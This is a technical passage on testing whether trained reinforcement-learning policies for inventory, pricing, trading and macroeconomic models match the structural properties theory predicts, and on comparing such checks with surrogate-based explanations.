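Jiang and colleagues don't discuss the mismatch, so any explanation of it is an interpretation. The surges may have emptied the shelves, in which case the description of stock is a mistake. The network would then have recommended less when it had less to sell, in line with the proposition. Alternatively, the ordering network may have reacted to each surge with large orders that arrived after demand had peaked. Stock would then have been high while recommendations were low, which would count against the proposition. A plot of stock on the shelf at each step would help to distinguish these cases.

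The term "demand smoothing" adds to the confusion because it can describe two goals. One is to keep demand level by promoting products when few customers want them. The other is to match demand to the available stock, which is what Proposition 3 describes. These goals can conflict. If 10 units arrive on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, matching demand to stock means selling far more on Monday, which makes demand less even.

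The researchers did not state in advance how they expected recommendations or stock to change after a surge, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure. They accepted weaker recommendations as levelling demand, but they could also have accepted stronger ones as clearing the extra stock that the surge had brought in. Only a lack of response would clearly have failed, and even that could be correct if stock had hardly changed.

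A regular wave in demand also makes the test ambiguous, because an immediate fall in recommendations looks the same as a rise delayed by half a cycle. If demand peaks every 20 steps, a network that raises recommendations 10 steps after each peak produces the same curve as one that lowers them at the peak. Delivery delays make such a lag plausible. A single surge would avoid the ambiguity, because the researchers could see which way recommendations moved first.

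The staggered peaks make it hard to attribute the response to timing. If the five waves are evenly spaced, total demand across the shop stays roughly constant while its mix changes. When demand for one product peaks, demand for others is near its lowest. The network may have reduced its recommendations for the popular product because they were more useful for the others. That would be coordination between products, as in Proposition 2, rather than the coordination over time that Proposition 3 describes.

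### Orders after a change in willingness

The test of adaptive ordering fits its proposition better. Jiang and colleagues applied similar waves to customers' willingness to buy and added up the orders placed during the delivery time after each shock. Orders rose and fell with willingness, the direction Proposition 4 predicts. The match is still approximate because the proposition assumes instant delivery and fixes total willingness over two days.

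However, a much simpler policy would produce the same pattern. Suppose deliveries take three steps and a product normally sells 4 units per step. A shock to willingness then raises sales to 6 units per step for three steps. A base-stock policy with a fixed target replaces whatever has just sold, so the three orders that follow these sales total 18 units instead of 12. The policy has no information about willingness and responds only to lower stock.

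Jiang and colleagues use "adaptive ordering" to mean that inventory planning in a coordinated system is "not just reactive to realized demand" but anticipates the demand that recommendations will create. We can't distinguish anticipation from reaction by adding up orders after each shock. A better test would raise willingness while keeping stock and past sales the same, and check whether the next order rises before any extra customers have bought. The ordering network must receive information about willingness for this test to work, because a network that receives only stock and past sales can't respond until sales change.

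### Training the networks together or separately

The appendix contains stronger evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained the ordering and recommendation networks to maximise total profit, then compared them with three alternatives. In the first, the ordering network was trained only to minimise inventory costs. In the second, the recommendation network was trained only to maximise sales revenue minus the cost of recommendations. In the third, each network was trained on its own department's goal.

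For each arrangement, the researchers trained 20 pairs of networks and ran each pair for 100 episodes. At 100 steps per episode, that makes 200,000 steps per arrangement, although the paper reports 200,000 as the total for all four. They then calculated correlations among the net inventories and recommendation intensities of all five products.

When both networks had total profit as their goal, a product's net inventory correlated positively with its own recommendations and negatively with those for other products. Recommendations for different products mostly correlated negatively with each other, while the inventories of different products were almost uncorrelated. When both networks had departmental goals, the correlations between inventory and recommendations were weaker and more erratic, while those within each department were stronger. Changing only one network's goal also altered the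 pattern.

This comparison improves on the time plot because it covers every product and many training runs, and shows what happens when the objective changes. A recommendation makes a product sell faster, which on its own would lower that product's stock and leave more of the others unsold. The reported correlations have the opposite signs, so they probably reflect a response by at least one of the networks. They can't show which one, and a shared cause could still account for part of the pattern.

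The paper shows the correlations as heatmaps and describes the differences in words. It doesn't give the average correlation for each arrangement or say how much the correlations varied between training runs, so it is unclear whether most separately trained pairs had weak correlations or a few badly trained pairs distorted the pattern.

Profits also favoured joint training:

| Networks that pursued a departmental goal | Average profit | 95% interval | Inventory cost | Revenue after recommendation costs |
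|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 584.32 | 561.88 to 606.75 | 289.34 | 873.65 |
| Recommendation only | 476.89 | 418.87 to 534.91 | 391.55 | 868.44 |
| Ordering only | 352.37 | 266.77 to 437.98 | 505.67 | 858.04 |
| Both | 157.82 | −139.08 to 454.71 | 681.29 | 839.10 |

Inventory costs account for 92% of the 426.50 gap between the first and last rows. Jiang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to features of the simulation. One likely feature is that recommendations can't change expected total demand, which limits how much revenue can vary.

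The table also suggests that something other than the goals went wrong. All the alternatives started from the jointly trained networks, and the researchers retrained only those that were to pursue a departmental goal. When they retrained the ordering network alone to minimise inventory costs, those costs rose from 289.34 to 505.67. If the recommendation network stayed the same, the ordering network would have done better on its own goal by keeping its old policy. The recommendation network also earned less revenue after being retrained for revenue than before. Jiang and colleagues treat joint training's better results on each department's own measure as evidence for coordination. But the retrained networks may simply have learned badly, since they became worse at the goals they were trained for.

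Poor retraining could also explain the erratic correlations. The profit interval is about 13 times as wide when both networks are trained on departmental goals as it is under joint training, so some pairs probably performed very badly. A useful control would retrain the original networks in the same way, including the separate value estimates for each network, but keep total profit as the goal. If profits and correlations stayed the same as before retraining, the departmental goals would be the more likely cause of the change.

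Joint training also earned the most in eight variations of the simulation, which changed the distribution of demand, the cost of recommendations, the number of customers or products, and whether customers waited. For example, with lost sales it earned 573.06, while separate goals earned 394.17. (With 40 customers, the figures for joint training don't add up. Revenue minus inventory cost is 1,318.03, but the paper gives a profit of 1,209.27. Joint training leads on either figure.)

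The order of the other arrangements was less stable. In four of the eight variations, two networks with departmental goals earned more than at least one arrangement in which only one network had such a goal. Most of these differences may be noise, because the intervals overlap. For these variations, the researchers report profits, costs and revenue but don't repeat the tests of behaviour, so the results show that the financial advantage of joint training is robust, but not that synchronised adjustment is.

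### The influence of theory on the design

Jiang and colleagues used the same theory to design the networks and to judge their behaviour. Their analysis suggested that ordering is the simpler problem once demand is known, while recommendations for different products affect each other. They therefore gave ordering its own network, with layers of 128 units instead of 384 and an initial learning rate 50 times as high.

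The learning speeds encourage one of the expected patterns, but nothing in the design forces orders to rise with recommendations, whereas a monotone network guarantees the direction of a response. The ordering network learns quickly so that it can find the best orders for the current recommendations before those change much. Proposition 1 describes this same relationship between orders and recommendations. The match is therefore weaker evidence that reinforcement learning would discover the pattern without help.

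The researchers note that the weak correlations between the inventories of different products fit the intuition that ordering decisions are largely independent. That intuition was a reason for the design, so this agreement is not fully independent support.

They already had the networks needed to check how much the two-network design mattered. To compare learning speeds, they had trained a single network to make both decisions. It failed with the larger learning steps but eventually settled on a stable policy with the smaller ones, using at least twice as much computation. If that network showed the same correlations and responses to shocks, the two-network design could not be the reason for them.

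### A sharper test

Jiang and colleagues control the simulator, so they could run perturbation tests on pairs of identical shops, as described earlier, and state the expected direction in advance:

- **Recommendations.** Strengthen the recommendation for one product for a few steps. Net inventory for that product should rise or stay the same, and it should fall or stay the same for the others.
- **Stock.** Add 10 units of one product and leave everything else unchanged. The network should recommend that product at least as strongly as before, and the others no more strongly.
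- **Delivery dates.** Bring part of a delivery forward and reduce a later one by the same amount. Recommendations should shift towards the earlier date. This tests Proposition 3 directly, without a demand shock.

The researchers could repeat each test for all 5 products in all 20 trained pairs of networks, giving 100 results per prediction from each starting state. They could report how many results show a change in the expected direction, a change in the wrong direction, or no change. Running the same tests on untrained networks and on a base-stock policy with simple recommendation rules would show which responses required learning.

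## What a match or a mismatch can and cannot show

A structural check and a reward measurement together have four possible results. The table lists the likely causes of each result and a test that would help tell those causes apart. A reward counts as high if it is close to or above a good benchmark, such as the known optimum or the best simple rule.

| Result | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
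| Match, high reward | The policy is sound; nearly every policy would match; the design forces the property; the researcher chose the property afterwards | Check a sharper property, and run the same check on policies that should fail it |
| Match, low reward | The response has the right form but the wrong level; the property is compatible with bad outcomes; the benchmark uses information that the policy lacks | Shift the level of the actions and measure the reward again |
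| Mismatch, high reward | The violations lie in states that the policy rarely visits; the simplified model omits something that matters | Replace the violating actions with permitted ones and compare the rewards |
| Mismatch, low reward | Training failed; the code or the test contains a mistake; the simplified model is wrong and the policy is poor as well | Train and test a policy in the simplified model itself, where the theorem holds |

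### A match with a high reward

The more often faulty policies match, the less a match should raise a researcher's confidence that a policy is sound. Suppose that a policy is equally likely to be sound or faulty before the check, and that orders fall as stock rises in 95% of sound policies and 80% of faulty ones. Out of 100 sound and 100 faulty policies, 175 would match, and 95 of those would be sound, so a match raises the probability that a policy is sound only from 50% to 54%. A mismatch would be more informative, because only 5 of the 25 policies that fail the check would be sound, which lowers the probability to 20%.

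The *likelihood ratio* is the share of sound policies that match divided by the share of faulty policies that match. Here it is 95/80, or 1.19. Multiplying the odds that a policy is sound by this ratio gives the odds after a match. Ordering less when the shelf is full is weak evidence of soundness because many poor policies do it too, including a rule that keeps the shelf near 8 units regardless of profit. If 90% of sound policies had a property and only 10% of faulty ones did, the ratio would be 9, and a match would raise the probability that a policy is sound from 50% to 90%.

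These percentages are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones. They would train many policies, test them all under conditions that reveal faults, such as a sudden surge in demand, and count how many of the policies that failed and how many of those that succeeded had the property beforehand. The policies that Maggiar and colleagues trained on grocery data would be enough for such a count.

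### Pricing programs and apparent punishment

The best-studied dispute over a match concerns programs that set prices. Repeated-game theory explains how two competing firms can keep prices high without an agreement. Either firm could gain in the short term by undercutting the other, but neither has a reason to if the cut would set off a period of low prices that costs it more than the cut earns. Economists call this period a punishment. They reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that the threat of punishment sustains, not high prices that persist because firms overlook a chance to earn more.

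Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs learn this arrangement by trial and error. Two programs used Q-learning, the table-based method described earlier. In each period, each chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the previous period. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.93. After learning had settled, the programs earned 85% of the extra profit available from full collusion, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

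The researchers then ran a perturbation test in which they forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let both programs respond. The other program cut its price too, and in most cases prices returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it.

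Two further results supported the idea that the programs were punishing price cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further in the next period, which would be odd if they were merely drifting back to their resting point. Programs with no memory, which couldn't punish, priced almost competitively, as did programs that gave little weight to future profit. With a discount factor of 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16% of the maximum, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 percentage points of that. Below 0.35, the extra profit rose slightly again, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect of the lower discount factor on the speed of learning.

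But the theory allows many forms of punishment, so a wide range of responses would have counted as a match. The programs never used *grim trigger*, the strategy theorists use most often, in which a single price cut is followed by low prices forever. Their responses were closer to another strategy in the literature, but with a milder first response and a gradual return.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that the same pattern can come from strategies that are not collusive. They reduced the choice to a high price and a low one. Each firm earns 0.3375 per period if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 0.3679. Undercutting therefore gains 0.0304 for one period, while each period of low prices costs 0.1146.

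The table compares two pairs of strategies. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, a firm charges the high price if the two prices were equal in the previous period and the low price if they differed. In the pair that den Boer and colleagues constructed, both firms charge the low price only after firm A has undercut firm B.

| Pair of strategies | Response when A cuts its price | Response when B cuts its price |
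|---|---|---|
| Both use win-stay, lose-shift | Both low for one period, then both high | Both low for one period, then both high |
| Constructed pair | Both low for one period, then both high | Both high immediately |

A price cut by firm A produces the same record under both pairs. But under the constructed pair, firm A keeps charging the high price no matter how often firm B undercuts it. Firm B could earn 0.3679 in every period by undercutting, instead of 0.3375, so it keeps its price high by mistake and not because of any threat from firm A.

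A tester can tell these two pairs apart by forcing a cut on each firm in turn. The example proves that the pattern can occur without collusion, but not that it is common. Fewer than 5% of the researchers' forced cuts were profitable. If most sessions had ended in pairs like this one, about half should have been, assuming that the researchers chose which firm to force without regard to its strategy.

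Den Boer and colleagues also object that averages can hide sessions with quite different price paths. They ask for a formal definition of punishment and a count of the sessions that satisfy it. In their simulations with two prices, 41% of runs ended with both firms using win-stay, lose-shift, and 2.4% with both using grim trigger. Another 53% ended in pairs that were not in equilibrium, meaning at least one firm could have done better by changing its strategy. Both firms nevertheless charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not come from collusive equilibria.

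Calvano and colleagues had checked for equilibrium directly. In about half of their sessions, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged, and the average loss from imperfect responses was 0.2%. This is better evidence of competence than the price pattern, because it compares each program with the best it could have done. But a program can respond nearly optimally without punishing the other.

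Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, tested the opposite perturbation, a price rise, and found that it also led to aggressive price wars. A firm has no need to deter its rival from charging more, so this result suggests a simpler description: the programs react to any departure from their usual prices. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that the behaviour is "admissible in equilibrium". Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that the collusion would still be genuine, since even under grim trigger, firms respond to a price rise with low prices. But they find it puzzling that programs learn such a response by trial and error.

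The same paper also simulates a control market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Programs without memory can't collude in this market, so their prices should stay close to cost. When these programs experimented at random, prices settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Prices stayed much higher under *optimistic initialisation*, in which a program starts with inflated estimates of what every price will earn and tries another price whenever one earns less than expected. A forced price cut led to punishment when the programs experimented at random, had a memory and valued future profit, but not when collusion was impossible. The perturbation test can therefore detect at least one type of spurious collusion.

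Later work has not settled the dispute. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a market simple enough that strategies can be read directly instead of inferred from prices, and reports that the most successful programs learned win-stay, lose-shift. Lambin, however, argues in a conference abstract that prices rise because the programs learn simultaneously, and that the apparent punishments are spurious. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025, revised November 2026), Chica, Guo and Lerman derive conditions on the learned values under which high prices persist once experimentation ends. Because the shape of the price curve fits several explanations, the best evidence for punishment comes from complete strategies and controls.

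Even the high reward depends on when one measures it. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, all profit after period 165 contributes less than 0.1% of the discounted total, according to the 2022 version, while learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. During the first 165 periods, the programs choose prices almost at random. Random choice earns 0.2799 per period, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly profits, because most available prices are above the competitive one. An untrained control would therefore reproduce much of the extra profit.

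### Two sources of the same trading profits

Two different learning processes can produce similar profits in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) first modeled a market where several speculators have private information about an asset. The speculators can earn more as a group if each trades cautiously, because large orders move the price and reveal what the trader knows. When the researchers replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs, the programs earned more than competitive profits without agreeing or communicating.

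Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms behind the profits. One is a *price-trigger strategy*, in which a suspicious price movement sets off a punishment for aggressive trading. It arises when there is little random trading to obscure the price and many investors trade without responding to information. The other, which arises under other conditions, is *over-pruning*, a learning bias that makes programs discard options too readily.

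Discarding options can distort learning. Suppose an aggressive trade earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 8, but luck can add or subtract 6. If a program's first aggressive trade earns 4, it switches to cautious trading, and once it stops experimenting, it never corrects its estimate. If the first aggressive trade earns 16, the program repeats it and soon learns the true average. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. If every program learns to trade cautiously in this way, their profits may look collusive even though none of them would punish an aggressive trader.

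A researcher can't distinguish the mechanisms by profits alone, but might be able to with a perturbation test that forces one program to trade aggressively for a few periods. Under a price-trigger strategy, the other programs should respond and make the deviation unprofitable. Under over-pruning, the other programs should not punish the deviation, and the deviating program may earn more than before.

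Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. Economists use the term more broadly, but when a behaviour is named after a theory, readers may still assume that the theory's mechanism produced it.

### A match with a low reward

The simplest cause of this result is a policy with the right form but the wrong level. In the shop where the best policy raises stock to 8 units, a policy that raises it to 5 would have every property in the earlier table, including the base-stock form, but would earn an average of 21.1 per day instead of 26.1. A researcher can test for this by raising the target one unit at a time and measuring the reward. If the reward improves, the policy has learned how to respond to stock but not how much to hold.

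If no change of level helps, the benchmark may be unattainable because it uses information that the policy lacks, such as the true demand probabilities.

A policy may also match the property and still produce a bad outcome. Epivent and Lambin found that pricing programs sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from them. A researcher who looked only for punishment would have recorded a match. The theory allows this because the threat of punishment can sustain many prices, including ones that leave both firms worse off.

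### A mismatch with a high reward

The violations in Amazon's policies for delayed deliveries had little effect on the reward because they occurred mostly in states the shop rarely visited. But a policy can also earn a high reward by breaking the property, if the simplified model leaves out something that matters.

Suppose a shop's head office sends 10 extra units before every promotion but doesn't include the promotion calendar in the policy's inputs. On an ordinary morning, the shop opens with 2 units and expects to sell 8, so it should order 6. Before a promotion, it opens with 12 units and expects to sell 30, so it should order 18. The best order rises with stock because high stock is a sign that a promotion is coming. This would count as a violation under a simplified model in which demand doesn't depend on stock.

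To find out whether the policy or the model is at fault, the researcher can compare a pair of identical simulated shops, as in the earlier perturbation tests. One follows the policy, and the other replaces the first order with the nearest order that the property allows. Both then follow the policy. Over many repetitions, there are three possible results:

- **The permitted order earns more.** The policy has a fault, because this one change would improve it.
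- **The two orders earn about the same.** The violation has little effect in that state, although it could still matter if it occurs in many states.
- **The policy's own order earns more.** The simplified model may have left something out. This evidence is weaker, because the policy's later orders may suit its own first order better than the replacement.

In the promotion example, the policy's order would earn more. The researcher could confirm the cause by adding the calendar to the inputs and training a new policy. The new policy's orders should fall as stock rises when the calendar is held fixed. Even so, the original policy would order too much if head office began sending extra stock for some other reason.

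### A monetary model that the networks did not follow

A theorem can also fail to predict a trained policy because it describes a different kind of learner. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, a Bank of England working paper, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to act as the household in a small model of an economy. Each quarter, the household decides how much to consume, save in bonds and work. The central bank sets the interest rate according to inflation, and the government sets taxes according to its debt. The model has two *steady states*, in which nothing changes from one quarter to the next. One has annual inflation of 4%, the central bank's target, and the other has 0.56%.

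The earlier theory simplifies the model by *linearising* it, which replaces its curves with straight lines near a steady state, and by assuming that the household forecasts inflation and debt by averaging past values. Under this theory, the household can learn the steady state only if either monetary or fiscal policy is active, but not both. Monetary policy is *active* if the interest rate rises by more than inflation does, and fiscal policy is active if taxes respond too weakly to debt to keep the government solvent. A policy that is not active is *passive*.

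The networks reached the steady state in all four cases. Chen and colleagues explain that the networks are trained to maximise the household's long-run utility directly, so the behaviour of the linearised system doesn't constrain them.

But this result relied on a rule that the researchers had added to training. Once one of the household's choices came within 0.01% of its steady-state value, the rule fixed it there. The rule could therefore have made a choice appear to have settled at that value when it was only passing through.

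Chen and colleagues also trained a network without the rule, for active monetary and passive fiscal policy. It reached the steady state after about 750,000 learning steps and then moved away. When they extended training to 10 million steps, the household's choices moved in long cycles around the steady state. Giving the network a much longer memory made no real difference. Yet according to the theory, this is one of the two policy combinations in which the household can learn the steady state.

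The drift is the clearer departure from the theory because the network produced it without the rule. The success in the two supposedly unlearnable combinations is harder to interpret. A control could centre the rule on an arbitrary point, such as 0.2% above the steady state. If the household appeared to learn that point too, the rule would explain the result.

In another experiment with the same rule, the networks could explore a region that contained both steady states. They converged to the one with 4% inflation, although the household's utility is higher at 0.56%. The household's choices therefore matched the theoretical conditions for a steady state but earned it a lower reward than the other steady state would have.

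### A mismatch with a low reward

A mismatch usually points to a problem with training or testing. Rawat notes that small implementation choices can determine whether a reinforcement-learning method converges or diverges. The test may also be wrong, for example because the researcher reversed the expected sign or entered stock on the wrong scale.

A good next step is to run the same training code and the same test in the simplified model, where the researcher knows that the property holds and can often calculate the best reward. If the new policy also fails, the problem must be in the code, the training settings or the test. If it succeeds, the researcher can restore the omitted features one at a time, such as delivery delays, lost sales and promotions, retrain after each change, and look for an explanation in the feature that makes the property disappear. Replacing individual orders, as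 described above, then shows whether the policy is handling that feature badly or the property no longer applies.

The violation and the low reward may also have separate causes. Suppose the policy that restocks to 5 units also orders 2 units whenever it has 12, which violates the property. A shop that opens with an empty shelf never holds more than 5 units, so correcting the violation would leave its average reward at 21.1. A researcher who stopped there would miss the fault that lowers the reward, which is restocking to only 5 units.

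### Choosing properties after seeing the plots

The likelihood ratio assumes that the researcher chose the property before looking at the policy's behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that theory suggests ten independent patterns, and that a sound policy has a 90% chance of showing each one, while a faulty policy has a 50% chance.

If the researcher names three patterns in advance, a sound policy shows all three 73% of the time and a faulty one 12.5% of the time. A full match therefore raises the probability that the policy is sound from 50% to 85%. If the researcher instead looks at all ten patterns and reports three that match, a faulty policy will match at least three 95% of the time, and a sound one almost always will. Three reported matches then raise the probability from 50% to only 51%.

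Researchers may also make less obvious choices, such as which product to plot, which time lag to use or which direction counts as agreement, as in the test where Jiang and colleagues could have read either response to a demand surge as a success. They also choose the training settings. Chen and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, in tenfold steps until learning converged, ending at one ten-thousandth of the default. This is a reasonable way to show that a network *can* learn the steady state, but it gives little evidence of how often networks would do so under settings chosen for other reasons.

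Researchers can still learn from patterns they notice in a plot. They can look for patterns in some of the trained networks, write them down, and then test them on networks they haven't yet examined. Reporting every property they tested, including the failures, lets readers judge how selective the final list is.

### Structure imposed in training

A property that the design guarantees is no evidence of learning. If a network is guaranteed to be monotonic, all sound policies and all faulty ones have the property, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing the property doesn't change the odds that the policy is sound. A penalty on violations has a similar effect if it works well. If 99% of sound policies and 98% of faulty ones have the property under the penalty, the ratio is 1.01.

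The researcher then has to look for evidence in properties that the design leaves open. For example, if a formula subtracts current stock from a target, the target's response to the purchase cost can still be informative because the network has to learn that response. Similarly, when a training rule like the one in the monetary model holds the household at the steady state, reaching that state is weak evidence, but the household's behaviour before the rule takes effect may be informative.

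### How several properties can add up

Defenders of structural checks can reply that these limits apply to single, loose properties. Several sharp properties can together be strong evidence if they are independent and the researcher fixes them in advance. Suppose each of four such properties appears in 90% of sound policies and 30% of faulty ones. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so four matches multiply the odds that the policy is sound by 81, which raises a probability of 50% to 98.8%. About a third of sound policies would fail at least one check, so a single failure need not be decisive. Three matches and one failure would still raise the probability from 50% to 79%.

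The instant-delivery shop comes close to this standard, because the trained policy did well on its reward, its targets and the slope of its orders. A policy can easily pass one of these tests and fail another, as the network trained on only three products did.

The argument fails if one fault can produce all the matches. For a delivery delay of seven periods, there are 35 slope inequalities. If each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.19 and all were independent, passing all 35 would raise a probability of 50% to 99.8%. But a policy that always orders the same amount satisfies all of them, so the 35 results may be little more evidence than a single one.

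Researchers can make properties more independent by choosing each one to rule out a different alternative explanation. For pricing programs, forcing each firm in turn to cut its price would catch pairs like the one that den Boer and colleagues constructed. Removing the programs' memory would reveal high prices that don't depend on punishment. Researchers can also vary demand, because a boom makes undercutting more tempting, and firms may have to lower their prices to keep collusion stable. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, found that Q-learning programs with a medium discount factor charged less when demand was high and kept prices relatively high when it was low, as Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 theory predicts. A program that charged more whenever demand was high would fail this test.

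## How the check compares with other ways of explaining a policy

A structural check tests whether a policy obeys a theorem, while most other methods look for a description of the policy that people can follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how, and counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions.

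A structural check concerns the whole policy, but it doesn't fit any of the survey's four groups of methods for whole policies. The largest group, with 88 works, covers policies that people can read, which researchers either train in that form or fit as copies of existing policies. The other three cover decision problems restated in readable terms, summaries of behaviour, and visual tools. The closest category is "inspection", a type of visual analysis with only two works, in which researchers plot measurements such as how confidently a policy chooses its actions. Unlike a structural check, inspection doesn't require researchers to predict what the plots should show.

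Saulières's survey lists *model checking*, which verifies whether a system satisfies a stated property, as a neighbouring field that deserves more attention. One suggested property is whether a policy uses an action that the user considers dangerous. A structural check is similar, but its properties come from a proof about the best policy rather than from a user's requirements. The survey places Ault and colleagues' monotonic traffic controller under policies written as equations. Its taxonomy covers policies that are monotonic by design, but not tests of whether an ordinary network has learned to be monotonic.

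The table compares the structural check with the three main alternatives.

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | What would show the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural check | Does the policy respond as a theorem predicts? | The policy's action in any chosen state | States in which the policy breaks the property |
| Surrogate | What simple rule gives nearly the same actions? | The policy's actions in many states, and sometimes its estimates of future reward | New states in which the rule and the policy disagree |
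| Input attribution | Which inputs influenced this action? | The policy's actions under altered inputs, or its weights | An "important" input that can change without affecting the action |
| Internal analysis | What does the network compute on the way to the action? | The values inside the network, and a way to change them | An internal change that doesn't alter the action as predicted |

There is little direct evidence about which method works best. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers compared their method with another way of explaining a policy, and only 55 tested their explanations on users.

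### Fitting a readable copy

A *surrogate* is a simple model, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a formula, that imitates a trained policy. If each branch of a decision tree ends in a fixed order quantity, the tree needs nine endings to imitate the base-stock policy with a target of 8, one for each quantity from 0 to 8. If the branches can end in formulas, two are enough: 8 minus the stock when stock is 8 or less, and zero otherwise.

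Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, fit trees with formulas at the ends of their branches and turn them into rules. Their method has six steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record the states it visits.
2. Group similar states so that common situations don't dominate, then create new states by adding small random changes to the centre of each group.
3. Record the policy's action in each new state.
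4. Divide the states into regions and fit a linear formula to the actions in each. A dividing line can depend on a weighted sum of inputs, such as stock on the shelf plus goods in transit.
5. Merge neighbouring regions when a single formula fits both well enough.
6. Run the surrogate, add states in which its actions differ clearly from the policy's, and fit it again.

The last step is necessary because small errors can lead a surrogate into states that the original policy never visits.

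Lopez-Miguel and colleagues score the surrogate in three ways. *Fidelity* measures how closely its actions match the policy's, using the average squared difference. *Performance* is the surrogate's reward divided by the policy's. *Size* is the number of coefficients and conditions a reader must follow. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill, two rules with a total size of 16 earned as much reward as the original network.

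Across nine control tasks, a surrogate with smaller errors did not always earn more reward, because small errors can accumulate. This matters most in tasks such as balancing a double pendulum, where a slight deviation can make the run fail.

Fidelity also depends on which states are tested. A surrogate fitted to policy B from the first section at stock levels 0 to 8 would match it perfectly there but miss its faulty order at a stock of 12. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling around the visited states, but they deliberately keep the samples close to those states.

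### How many pieces a policy needs

Some policies have no short description. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) approximates a policy with a simpler model, called a surrogate. The method places reference points among the states and gives each point its own linear formula. In any state, the surrogate uses the formula of the nearest point. The method decides where to add points using the policy's *critic*, a second network that estimates the long-run reward of an action.

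| Task | Policy's reward | Surrogate's reward | Average number of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 |

A small surrogate can be informative. In one Mountain Car run with three formulas, the formula for the middle of the valley was:

force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

At a position of −0.5, this formula gives a leftward force of about 0.64 on a stationary car. Once the car is moving right faster than about 0.016, the force is to the right. The formula shows how the policy builds up speed by rocking the car back and forth. The Bipedal Walker surrogate is much harder to read, because it has 117 formulas with 24 inputs each, and it still loses 28% of the reward.

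Using the critic to place points kept the surrogates small. When Deproost and colleagues placed the points at random instead, the surrogate for Bipedal Walker needed 364 formulas and scored only 195.1. Their method adds points where the critic gives the surrogate's action a low value, but that value can be low because of the state rather than the action. In an inventory task, for example, an empty shelf has a lower value than a full one even if the surrogate orders the right amount. Comparing the critic's values for the policy's action and the surrogate's action would measure more directly how much the surrogate's error reduces the expected return.

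Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, avoid imitation by training a readable policy directly. They start with a *soft tree*, in which each branching point sends a case partly down both branches, so that training can adjust it gradually. As training proceeds, the splits become sharper until each case goes almost entirely one way. The researchers then remove the branches that make no difference. For steel bridge girders, this reduced a tree with 9,216 adjustable numbers to a single rule:

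repair if 5.72 × s₁ − 0.663 × s₂ ≤ 3.88; otherwise carry out routine maintenance

Here s₁ is the share of the girders in the best condition and s₂ is the share in the second-best. The rule's average lifetime cost was 1,594, only 3.5% more than a neural network's 1,541. Moayyedi and Yang trained the two separately, so the rule is not a surrogate for the network. Reading the rule shows how it makes decisions, but the network might reach its lower cost in a different way.

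Even a one-line rule is easy to misread. In practice, the rule selects repair whenever the share of girders in the best condition falls below a threshold of 68% to 71%, depending on s₂. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best, but the rule selects repair when 60% of the girders are in the best condition and 30% are in the second-best.

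A readable rule is also easy to edit. Moayyedi and Yang added a requirement for a more thorough rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girders were in the worst condition. This reduced the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561 in a new set of test runs.

### Finding properties that nobody derived

A structural check can test only the properties that someone has thought to derive, whereas a surrogate can reveal unexpected ones. Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained policies to divide traffic between a private link and a public Internet link. An action of 1 favours the private link as much as possible, and −1 favours the Internet link. They fitted this formula to an ordinary neural network:

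action = (2 − 8 × change in load − 20 × private-link delay − 10 × Internet losses) / exp(Internet load − Internet utilisation)

The formula scored −6.29, almost the same as the network's −6.28. Surprisingly, though, it sends more traffic to the Internet link when that link is losing more data. Singh and colleagues suggest that existing traffic slows down after losses, which leaves capacity for new traffic. They say such surprises may also result from inaccurate measurements.

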